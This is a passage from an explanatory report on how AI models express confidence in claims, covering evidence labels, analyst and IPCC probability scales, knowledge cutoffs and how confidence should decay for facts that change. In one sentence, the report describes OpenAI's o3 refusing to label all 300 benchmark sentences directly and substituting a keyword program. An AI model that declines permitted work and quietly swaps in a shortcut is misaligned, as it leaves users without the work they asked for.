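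The problem arises only when the verdict follows reasoning. P(True) avoids it by prompting the model for a one-letter judgement straight away, but this loses any benefit of reasoning first. Sampling several complete judgements keeps the reasoning but takes more compute.

### Neither true nor false

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" uses invented names, so a model can't have learned anything for or against it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used thousands of statements like this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* to test probes that classify claims as true or false. They call a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports the opposite strongly enough, and "neither" otherwise.

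An ordinary true-or-false probe has no "neither" category. Researchers train it only on true and false statements, and it scores every statement on a single scale from false to true. This training doesn't ensure that unfamiliar statements score near the middle. Across 16 open models, these probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them withhold a label. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe can't read it.

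Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got better results from a probe with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". But the probe may have learned to recognise strange names, which wouldn't help with a claim about a real drug whose trials had mixed results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that the method needs testing on more natural examples.

For such claims, a separate "conflicting" verdict is useful because it shows readers that more searching may not help. The verdict can also apply when a model is confident. One of Xu's examples is the claim "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with 96% confidence. Raising the cut-off wouldn't reliably catch such cases, since the panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly picked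 a side on conflicting claims and 93% when it correctly judged one-sided ones.

Offering "conflicting" as an extra verdict cut the share of conflicting claims on which the panel picked a side from 88.7% to 18.7%. But four newer models, tested one at a time, still picked a side on 21% to 48% of these claims, despite strong encouragement in the prompt to use "conflicting".

The extra verdict also creates new mistakes. When Xu had GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence for and against each claim before judging it, the model wrongly picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting, which cancels much of the gain. People also find the category difficult. Two reviewers who labelled the same 20 claims agreed on only 10, and they never agreed that a claim should stay "conflicting". The error rates above therefore depend on reference labels that may be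 unreliable.

As with the semaglutide claim earlier, fixing the scope can remove a conflict, here by judging healthy people and patients with lung disease separately.

### Publishing the verdict and the probability together

A sensible rule is to publish the probability, the cut-off and the verdict side by side, and to have software work out the verdict from the other two. The probability should come from a method that somebody has checked on similar claims, and it should always refer to the claim being true, because "false, 0.9" could mean either a 90% or a 10% chance of truth. The semaglutide example might look like this:

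> **Claim:** Semaglutide reduces heavy drinking in adults with alcohol use disorder (trials published by 24 October 2026).
> **Probability that it is true:** 0.80
> **For choosing drugs to test:** treat as true (cut-off 0.20)
> **For replacing an established treatment:** no verdict (cut-off 0.90)

If the system withholds a verdict, it should also indicate whether evidence is missing or conflicting. Readers who face different consequences from an error can then apply their own cut-off to the 0.80 probability.

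## Labelling claims as open, probable or established

A probability of 0.80 doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An evidence label is meant to add this by reflecting both how likely a claim is and how easily new evidence could change that likelihood. A claim is "open" if the evidence doesn't settle it, "probable" if the evidence favours it but could still shift, and "established" if it is very likely true and new evidence is unlikely to overturn it.

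### The case for labels

Readers can't look up whether GLP-1 drugs reduce heavy drinking the way they can look up the capital of Australia. They have to rely on the trials and on how experts weigh them. If a model gives this claim a probability of 0.8, it could take years to find out whether the model was right to favour it. But people who have read the trials can check today whether "probable" is a fair description of the evidence.

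A single probability also doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Someone who has watched a coin land heads on half of 10,000 tosses should give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. They might also give 0.5 to the claim that an untested supplement improves sleep. One more toss will barely change their estimate for the coin, but the first good trial of the supplement could move their estimate for that claim to 0.1 or 0.9.

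McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, similarly divides health claims into early, emerging and established. His example of an emerging claim is that GLP-1 drugs curb heavy drinking. He argues that chatbots sound equally sure at all three stages because they produce likely text and have no built-in record of which studies were good. McNeil founded Metafact, a company that deals with health evidence, and his essay argues for this view but reports no test of it.

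### The case against

Any boundary between labels is partly arbitrary. If "established" starts at a probability of 0.95, claims at 0.949 and 0.951 get different labels even though they are almost equally likely.

Labels also discard information. Suppose half of a calibrated model's "probable" claims have a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.9. A reader who sees the probabilities can expect a Brier score of 0.15, while one who sees only the label can do no better than 0.16, by assuming 0.8 for every claim. The average difference is small, but a patient who would rely on a claim about a drug only if its probability was above 0.85 can't tell which claims to act on.

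The most serious objection is that people can use "open" to cast doubt on settled matters. Cigarette companies spent decades calling the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven. Someone could call it an open question whether vaccines cause autism because no study can exclude every conceivable effect, but by that standard nothing in medicine would be established.

Chatbots can create the same impression without anyone intending it. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots on common medical questions. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, they often said these were unproven but still suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets, which the researchers called "false balance". According to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, the researchers worded the questions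 to push the chatbots towards misleading answers and used free versions from February 2025. The study is therefore better evidence that false balance happens than of how common it is now.

These objections are good reasons to publish the probability next to the label, and to require a stated reason for every "open".

### How intelligence analysts and climate scientists do it

Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, proposed a fixed scale in 1964, after finding that colleagues who had agreed on a phrase meant very different odds by it:

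| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 0 |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 |

The ranges leave gaps. An event with an 85% chance is "probable", but the 15% chance that it won't happen falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". The agency didn't adopt the scale, and many analysts still preferred words without numbers.

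Kent's scale also covers only likelihood. Suppose the only evidence for a planned attack is one informer, who says the attack is almost certain. An analyst who distrusts the informer might write "possible" instead of "almost certain". Readers would then see a lower likelihood without learning that the analyst lowered it because the source was weak.

The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, separates the likelihood of a claim from analysts' confidence in their judgement. The 2015 version defines seven ranges of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), with "likely" or "probable" covering 55–80%. Analysts can also state high, moderate or low confidence in a judgement. The National Intelligence Council explains that high confidence generally means good information, moderate confidence means plausible information without enough corroboration,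 and low confidence means questionable or fragmentary information. The directive forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. An analyst might therefore write, "The minister will probably resign this year. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it relies on one source."

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also has two scales. Its authors base confidence on two judgements:

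- **Evidence** is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency.
- **Agreement** is low, medium or high.

Together these lead to one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities. The guidance has a separate likelihood scale for probabilities, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. When a finding has a likelihood but no confidence level, readers can take the confidence to be high or very high.

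The same word can mean different things on these scales. A claim at 58% is "likely" under Directive 203, but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not", and 58% is too low for Kent's "probable". Anyone who uses such words should therefore publish the probability range each one covers.

The IPCC's separate judgements of evidence and agreement also show why a claim is open. Limited evidence means researchers haven't done enough studies, while low agreement usually means the existing studies conflict or the experts interpreting them disagree.

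### A procedure for assigning the labels

The three labels are simpler than either two-scale system, so it makes sense to judge likelihood and evidence separately and combine them only at the end. One way to do this is:

1. Write the claim with a date, a scope and a rule for deciding whether it is true. Split it if it contains more than one claim.
2. List the evidence. For each item, note the source and whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Count several papers about the same trial as one item.
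3. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high.
4. Estimate the probability that the claim is true, using a method that somebody has checked on similar claims.
5. Imagine the most damaging result that a good new study could plausibly report in the next few years, and estimate the probability again.
6. Call the claim established if the evidence is robust, agreement is high, and the probability is at least 0.95 now and would stay above 0.9 after the damaging result. Call it probable if it misses that standard but has a probability of at least 0.7 and at least medium evidence. If the probability is below 0.3, repeat the procedure for the opposite claim. Call everything else open.
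7. Publish the label with the probability, the date and a one-sentence reason.

These cut-offs are only a suggestion. Users should choose their cut-offs before labelling any claims, and set them higher where mistakes would have serious consequences.

The table applies the procedure to the three recurring examples and a contested claim about microplastics. The probabilities are rough judgements:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Probability now | After a damaging result | Label |
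|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Robust | High | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Established |
| Andy Burnham was UK prime minister on 24 October 2026 | Robust | High | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | Established |
| Semaglutide reduces heavy drinking in adults with alcohol use disorder | Medium | Medium | 0.8 | 0.5 | Probable |
| Microplastics in arteries cause heart attacks | Limited | Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | Open |

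The prime minister claim is established only because it includes a date. The label for the semaglutide claim also depends on its narrow scope. If "GLP-1 drugs reduce heavy drinking" refers to every drug in the class, it includes exenatide, which showed no significant effect on the main drinking outcome. That broader claim should probably be labelled open, and so should the claim that semaglutide works through the brain's reward system.

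McNeil's example of an early claim is the link between microplastics and heart attacks, for which he describes the evidence as a few small studies. Even if people with microplastics in their arteries have more heart attacks, they may differ from other people in ways that explain this. The published reason should therefore say that the evidence is limited, so that readers know more studies could settle the matter. A claim labelled "open" may still be true and worth worrying about.

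The claim "vaccines cause autism" is publicly disputed, but the matter is settled. Its probability is far below 0.3, so under step 6 the label goes to the opposite claim, that vaccines don't cause autism. The evidence for this is robust and includes several very large studies, so the label is "established". Agreement in step 3 means agreement among people who have assessed the evidence, so the public dispute doesn't make the claim "open".

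Before anyone relies on the labels, two people should each label the same sample of claims without seeing the other's answers. This check matters because they may disagree, as Xu's two reviewers did on half of their verdicts.

### Can models choose the label that experts would?

IPCC reports give a confidence level for many of their findings, so researchers can test whether models identify how sure the experts are. In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 such sentences from the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment. They removed the levels from 300 of them and asked three models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. GPT-4 chose correctly for 44.3% of the sentences, or 47.0% after seeing four solved examples. Random guessing would get 25%, and three college-educated people without climate expertise got about 36%.

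All three models rated the low- and medium-confidence findings too highly. Part of this is unavoidable, because a wrong rating for a "low" finding can only be too high. Over all 300 sentences, GPT-4's ratings after seeing examples were only 0.08 of a level too high on average. Those from Cohere's Command-XL were 0.68 of a level too high, which is real overconfidence.

Some of the models' success may have come from memory. GPT-3.5 distinguished the confidence levels about twice as well in the volume published before its training data ended as in the two later ones. The volumes cover different subjects, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

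Newer models did little better on the same 300 sentences. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without web search, 48.7%. With 300 sentences, chance alone could move that score by almost 6 points either way. RoBERTa, a far smaller language model that the researchers trained on the other sentences in the collection, scored 53.7%.

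A score in the forties may not require much knowledge of climate science. OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 sentences directly and eventually wrote a short program that assigned levels based on words such as "suggest" and "unlikely". The program got 40.7% right, more than the human volunteers did.

#### Longer reasoning

Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens of reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could use before choosing a level:

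| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy on climate findings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 | up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 (the maximum) | 41.7% |

As the limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the amount by which the model overrated the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%.

A second experiment repeated the test with 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with it, and was 62.2% at the maximum. Overrating grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens. These figures are harder to interpret than those from the first experiment, because one of the agency's five classes is "not classifiable", which is closer to "open" than to a low level of confidence and so doesn't fit well on a single scale.

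Lacombe and colleagues' results are good evidence that more reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement of how strong the evidence for a claim is. Their conclusion that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration is too strong, because they tested only one model, and its accuracy on the climate findings fell and then fully recovered. They also measured agreement with experts' ratings, which isn't calibration in the usual sense.

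The result is compatible with the LifeEval results described earlier, where reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, because the tasks differ. A model can work out a probability of death by reasoning about ages and lifespans, but it can't work out what a panel of climate scientists thought of studies it doesn't remember. Reasoning at length about the panel's view may only produce arguments for a finding that already sounds plausible.

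#### Searching for the evidence

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at identifying the IPCC's confidence levels from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models mostly lack access to the right evidence. However, the IPCC's reports are online, with the correct level printed at the end of each sentence, so the model may have looked up the answer.

*AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a test that asks AI systems to search the web and write conclusions about more than 9,000 scientific questions that experts have already answered in published reviews. The systems looked for those reviews even when instructed not to. Finding an expert's label is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that a model could label a claim that no expert panel has assessed.

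### Do models overstate research findings?

If McNeil is right, we would expect models to make findings sound firmer or broader than the research supports. Recent studies give some reason to think so, but they mostly measure how models rate scientific statements rather than what models write in answers.

One possible cause is that paywalls often prevent models from reading more than an article's abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles stated their main result. The abstract, discussion and conclusions were rated separately for 14,149 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the discussion had the weakest claims on average. In the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, the sections made similarly strong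 claims.

A model that reads only abstracts could therefore miss caveats that appear later in the article, but Thelwall didn't test whether this makes its answers overconfident. The model in the study also saw the whole article when it rated the abstract, and all the journals came from one publisher.

Wording could have a similar effect. "GLP-1 drugs reduce heavy drinking" is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote each as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from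 ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. For the generics, the differences from laypeople's ratings were:

| | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models rated the generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did, while the specialists rated them as narrower and less credible. This doesn't prove the models were wrong, because the study had no correct ratings to compare with. One of the conclusions, that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, deserves a high credibility rating.

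In a second part of the study, which is closer to how models write, Peters and colleagues asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment. Only 6% of people chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, but DeepSeek mostly chose "suggests", as people did, so not all models prefer sweeping statements.

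#### Too quick to refute

Models can also err in the other direction when the evidence is thin. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compiled 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases covering molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The databases support 403 of the claims and refute the other 315. A model could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain".

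On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time when it read one relevant, expert-chosen abstract. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases, the model answered "refute" too often because it treated a lack of explicit support as evidence against the claim. A labelling system that made this mistake would label many open or probable claims false. To avoid this, step 2 of the procedure separates evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that neither supports nor contradicts it.

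Models also differ widely in how often they answer "uncertain". On 85 claims about nuclear physics, without search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7%. Gemini's answers matched the database on 31% of the claims. Low scores were expected because Ai and colleagues had removed nuclear physics claims that a model could answer correctly without searching, but Gemini should have answered "uncertain" much more often.

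The test can't show whether models use "uncertain" for the right claims, because every claim in it has a settled answer. To test the "open" label, researchers would need to include claims that experts consider unsettled.

The most useful result for labelling comes from Ai and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of 200 claims, giving it the same papers in different forms. It agreed with the databases 65% of the time when it read abstracts, 70% when it read full texts where available, and 77% when it read a list of relevant facts, each with its source and a note of whether it supported or contradicted the claim. This is a good reason to have a model write the list in step 2 before anyone chooses a label. A person should still check claims labelled open, because similar lists in Xu's experiment led GPT-5.6 Terra to call more one-sided claims conflicting.

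## Facts that go out of date

A claim about who was prime minister on a given date stays true, but someone who asks a chatbot "Who is the prime minister?" wants to know who holds the office today. A model answering from memory can only name whoever held it when its training text ended, so its confidence should be lower the more time has passed since then.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* points out that this date can be very different from the model's launch date, so a new model may still have old information.

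Developers usually state the cutoff as a single date, but the data thins out gradually before it because people go on writing about an event for years, in follow-up articles, reference works and books. If a developer stops collecting text at the end of June 2026, the data will include two years of writing about June 2024 but at most a few weeks about June 2026. Developers also combine collections that end at different times, and their post-training examples may be newer than the rest. A model's training data can therefore cover one event in June but not another in April.

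Old facts also tend to outnumber new ones in the training text. Keir Starmer had been prime minister for 18 months on 5 January 2026, according to To Vima's *TikTok* (2026), and Burnham replaced him on 20 July, so Starmer served for about two years. Suppose a model's training text runs to the end of August 2026, and articles naming the current prime minister appear at a steady rate. Articles naming Starmer as prime minister would then outnumber those naming Burnham by about 18 to 1.

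Training data can contain more text stating the old fact than the new one, which may help explain why models sometimes give an outdated answer even when the change happened before their cutoff. Models don't simply choose the most frequent answer, though, because the text also contains dates and sentences such as "Burnham replaced Starmer".

### How fast confidence should fall

Suppose a model's answer was right at its cutoff with probability p, and the fact changes at a constant rate of r times a year. Divide the t years since the cutoff into n short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), and the answer is still right with a probability of about:

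p × e^(−rt)

If prime ministers last four years on average, r is 1/4, or 0.25 a year. For a model that was rightly 98% sure at its cutoff and answers 18 months later, the formula gives:

0.98 × e^(−0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.67

If the model still states 98%, it is overconfident by 31 percentage points, although 98% was the right confidence when its training text ended.

The four-year average is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Burnham is the seventh prime minister in a decade, which means six changes in about ten years, or a rate of 0.6 a year:

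| Time since the cutoff | Average tenure of four years | Six changes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 18 months | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 years | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Six changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they came at random, a 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 0.22 to 1.3 a year, so the confidence after 18 months could be anywhere between 0.70 and 0.14. The formula shows that 0.98 is far too high, but the second decimal place of its result means little.

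#### When the formula fails

A constant rate implies that a prime minister who has served for three years is no more likely to leave next month than one who took office yesterday. Fixed election dates break this assumption. A US president near the end of a second term will almost certainly stay in office until the term ends and leave then. For a model whose cutoff fell at the start of that term, the formula with r = 0.25 gives 0.36 both the day before the term ends and the day after. For facts with a known schedule, a model should keep its confidence nearly flat until the date and then lower it sharply.

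The formula also assumes that this case is typical. To Vima reports a YouGov poll from December 2025 in which only 18% of Britons had a favourable opinion of Starmer, a record low for a British prime minister. A model with that poll in its training data had good reason to use a higher rate than usual, and Starmer left office seven months after the poll.

The formula does not account for facts that can change back. A football club can lose its place in the top division and regain it, so after many years the probability that it plays there should settle at some typical level instead of falling to zero.

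Finally, a model can't work out t without today's date, so the software has to put the date in the prompt.

### Can models tell which facts change?

To discount its confidence properly, a model needs some idea of whether a fact can change. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in six small, now old models from the Llama and Falcon families. It used facts from the Wikidata database and measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token.

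A mutable fact has several right answers over time. The goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon has played for both Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain, for example, and a model might split its probability between the clubs without registering that one answer replaced the other. Fierro and colleagues therefore included a control group of lasting facts with several right answers, such as which countries border Germany. These are the average confidences for two of the models:

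| | One lasting answer | Several lasting answers | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

All six models were least confident about the mutable facts. They also did worst on them, so the low confidence may reflect weak knowledge more than any sign that the facts could change. The confidence gap was much smaller in the chat version of Llama-2. Its confidence was 9 points lower on mutable facts than on facts with one lasting answer, while its score for matching the right answer was 24 points lower.

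The models' activations are better evidence that the models had some information about mutability, even if their answers didn't express it. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes to separate mutable facts from the control group, then tested the probes on kinds of fact they hadn't been trained on. The probes were right 74% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates.

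#### Asking the model directly

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether newer models can say which questions have stable answers, which they call evergreen. Their collection, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant, and linguists labelled each one as evergreen or mutable. The researchers gave 12 models ten solved examples and asked for a yes-or-no judgement of each test question. They scored the replies by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels:

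| | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| EG-E5, a small trained classifier | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 0.366 |

Pletenev and colleagues trained EG-E5 on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Training on questions from the same source gave it an advantage, and its lead over the best language models is small. But EG-E5 is far smaller than those models, so it would be practical to run on every question.

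The models' uncertainty was a much poorer guide. Pletenev and colleagues took 400 questions, half of them evergreen, and calculated two measures from the token probabilities of each answer. These were perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote, and the average entropy at each token. Across 11 models, the measures correlated with whether a question was mutable at only 0.17 to 0.35. Pletenev and colleagues report a weak trend towards stronger correlations in larger models, but their figures hardly support it. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.33 with 8 billion parameters and about 0.2 with 70 billion.

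Weak correlations make sense, because a model can give an outdated answer with high confidence or get a stable fact wrong. EG-E5's output alone was no better than chance at predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on six question sets. The p and r in the formula therefore need separate estimates.

A yes-or-no label doesn't give the rate r, though. A share price and a country's population are both mutable, but the share price can change within seconds, while the population hardly changes in a month. Someone still has to choose a rate for each kind of fact, for example by counting past changes.

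Answer keys also go out of date, so an up-to-date model can look wrong. Pletenev and colleagues found that one popular question set gave Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. They listed Milan as the answer for 2025, but that is now out of date too, because those games took place in February 2026.

### Outdated answers given as current

In mid-July 2026, just as the prime minister changed, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day. After ten weeks, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported that the models answered many questions reliably, and that none repeated the main false claims behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes several cases:

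- On 15 September, eight weeks after Burnham took office, DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025.
- When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days, for the women's European Championship, and 2022 on others.

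These errors probably have different causes. A training cutoff before July would explain DeepSeek's answer. The asylum payment had changed more than a year before the models were tested, so their training data may well have included the new figure, along with many more pages giving the old one. In the football case, the models that alternated between answers clearly had access to the right one, and repeated sampling could have revealed their uncertainty.

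Gemini also got a figure wrong by mixing up dates. For small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 and gave 12,210. The total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day's arrivals.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that answers sounded equally confident whether they were right or out of date. A reader who sees "Starmer" and "Canberra" in the same flat wording can't tell which to check.

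This problem seems to recur with the name of the prime minister. Tech.co's *Study* describes an earlier BBC test in which ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak, Starmer's predecessor, as prime minister after he had left office.

### Does search solve the problem?

Web search should help a great deal, because t is then measured from the date of the source instead of the cutoff. Suppose a search on 24 October finds a page from 29 September that names Burnham as prime minister, and the page has a 0.99 probability of having been right when it was published. At 0.6 changes a year, the confidence is 0.99 × e^(−0.6 × 25/365), or 0.95, compared with 0.40 from memory 18 months after the cutoff.

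This works only if the model searches, finds a recent page and bases its answer on it. Fierro and colleagues tested the last step in 2024 by beginning prompts with "Imagine that" and a new fact, then asking about that fact. Llama-2 Chat gave the new answer for 53% of mutable facts and 40% of facts with one lasting answer. Four of the six models gave the new answer most often for mutable facts, as they should. But "imagine" is a weak instruction to treat something as true, and current models may behave differently.

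Tests from 2026 suggest that products that search the web still give stale answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, ahead of the American midterm elections. Two of them, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, are built around web search. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

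The error rate on voting questions ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, with Copilot at one in four. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that Claude's answers on the ordinary website were comparable. The 13.9% includes errors not caused by outdated information, so the share of outdated answers must be lower.

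In a separate trial, Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before and again after publishing its fact checks. After publication, every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a broken aircraft window corrected itself. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

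In an informal test, Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions. Even with search on, Claude gave the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. All three chatbots correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup.

These tests show that search doesn't reliably remove outdated answers, but they don't measure how much it helps. To measure that, researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off.

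### How to date a claim

A claim that can change needs an "as of" date, the date of its source, and a time to check it again. The first two can differ, since a page published in September may report figures for June. The date someone looked the claim up can't replace either, because a search today can return a page from last year.

Rearranging the expiry formula gives the time to check again. If m is the lowest acceptable confidence, the check is due after:

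t = ln(p/m) / r

With p = 0.99, m = 0.95 and six changes in ten years, the interval is 0.069 years, or 25 days. With an average tenure of four years, it would be 60 days. The shorter interval seems wiser for a British prime minister at the moment, since checking takes very little effort. For a fact that changes on a schedule, such as the winner of an annual prize, the time to check is just after the next scheduled change.

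Full Fact's *Andy Burnham's first Labour Party conference speech as PM* (2026) can serve as the source for an example:

> **Claim:** Andy Burnham is the UK prime minister.
> **As of:** 29 September 2026
> **Source:** Full Fact's check of his conference speech, published 29 September 2026
> **Check again:** by 24 October 2026, or at once if there is news of a resignation or a leadership contest

Petrov's list still named Burnham on 24 October, so the new entry would cite the list, carry that date, and set the next check for 18 November.

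## Conclusions that new evidence may overturn

The expiry formula doesn't apply to a claim such as "semaglutide reduces heavy drinking", whose truth is fixed even though the evidence about it can change. A reader needs another way to judge how much a confidence of 0.8 might change.

### Two coins at 50%

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 100 of 200 tosses. Nobody knows anything about a second coin, which might favour either side by any amount. The right confidence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 for both coins.

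Now each coin lands heads four times in a row. If every possible bias of the unknown coin was equally likely at the start, the confidence in heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 5/6, or 0.83. For the coin with a record of 100 heads in 200 tosses, the confidence rises only to (100 + 4)/(200 + 4), or 0.51. The same four tosses raised confidence by 33 points for the unknown coin and by one point for the other, so the confidence about the unknown coin was much less resilient.

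*Credal resilience*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar pair of coins. It also explains that new information is usually worth more when a confidence has low resilience, because the information is more likely to change a decision. It refers readers to Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) and to a 1977 article by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who called the property resiliency. John Maynard Keynes had drawn a related distinction in 1921 between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the evidence behind it.

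People often express doubt about a number by replacing it with something vaguer, such as "fairly likely" for 0.8. In 2020, Gregory Lewis recommended stating the number's resilience instead, meaning how much new evidence could change it. For example, a writer can keep the 0.8 and add that the next large trial could raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.5.

### An honest confidence has no expected drift

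Those two possible results also say something about how likely each one is. Let x be the chance that the trial raises the confidence to 0.95. The average confidence after the trial has to equal the confidence today:

0.95x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.8, so x = 2/3

Someone who gave the good result only a 50% chance would expect their confidence to average 0.725 after the trial, so they should lower it to that level now rather than wait for the result.

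The law of total probability implies that today's confidence in a claim is the average of the confidences that might replace it after new evidence, each weighted by the chance of getting that result. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The rule requires only that the average expected change in an honest confidence be zero. One direction can still be more likely than the other, though people sometimes summarise the rule as saying that nobody can predict the direction. In the example, a rise is twice as likely as a fall, but the fall would be twice as large. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim should expect most new evidence to confirm it slightly, and a rare result to lower their confidence a lot.

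The rule requires a claim that stays the same, so it doesn't cover undated claims such as "Burnham is the prime minister".

If a model's confidence in a fixed claim drifts predictably, that is a fault readers can correct. For example, if its confidence in claims about drugs usually drops by about ten points when new trials come out, a reader can subtract ten points now.

### How much movement to expect

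The martingale property also fixes how much an honest confidence should move in total. Let c be the confidence now and c′ the confidence after the next piece of evidence, and write E for an average over everything that might happen. Since E[c′] = c:

E[(c′ − c)²] = E[c′²] − 2c·E[c′] + c² = E[c′²] − c²

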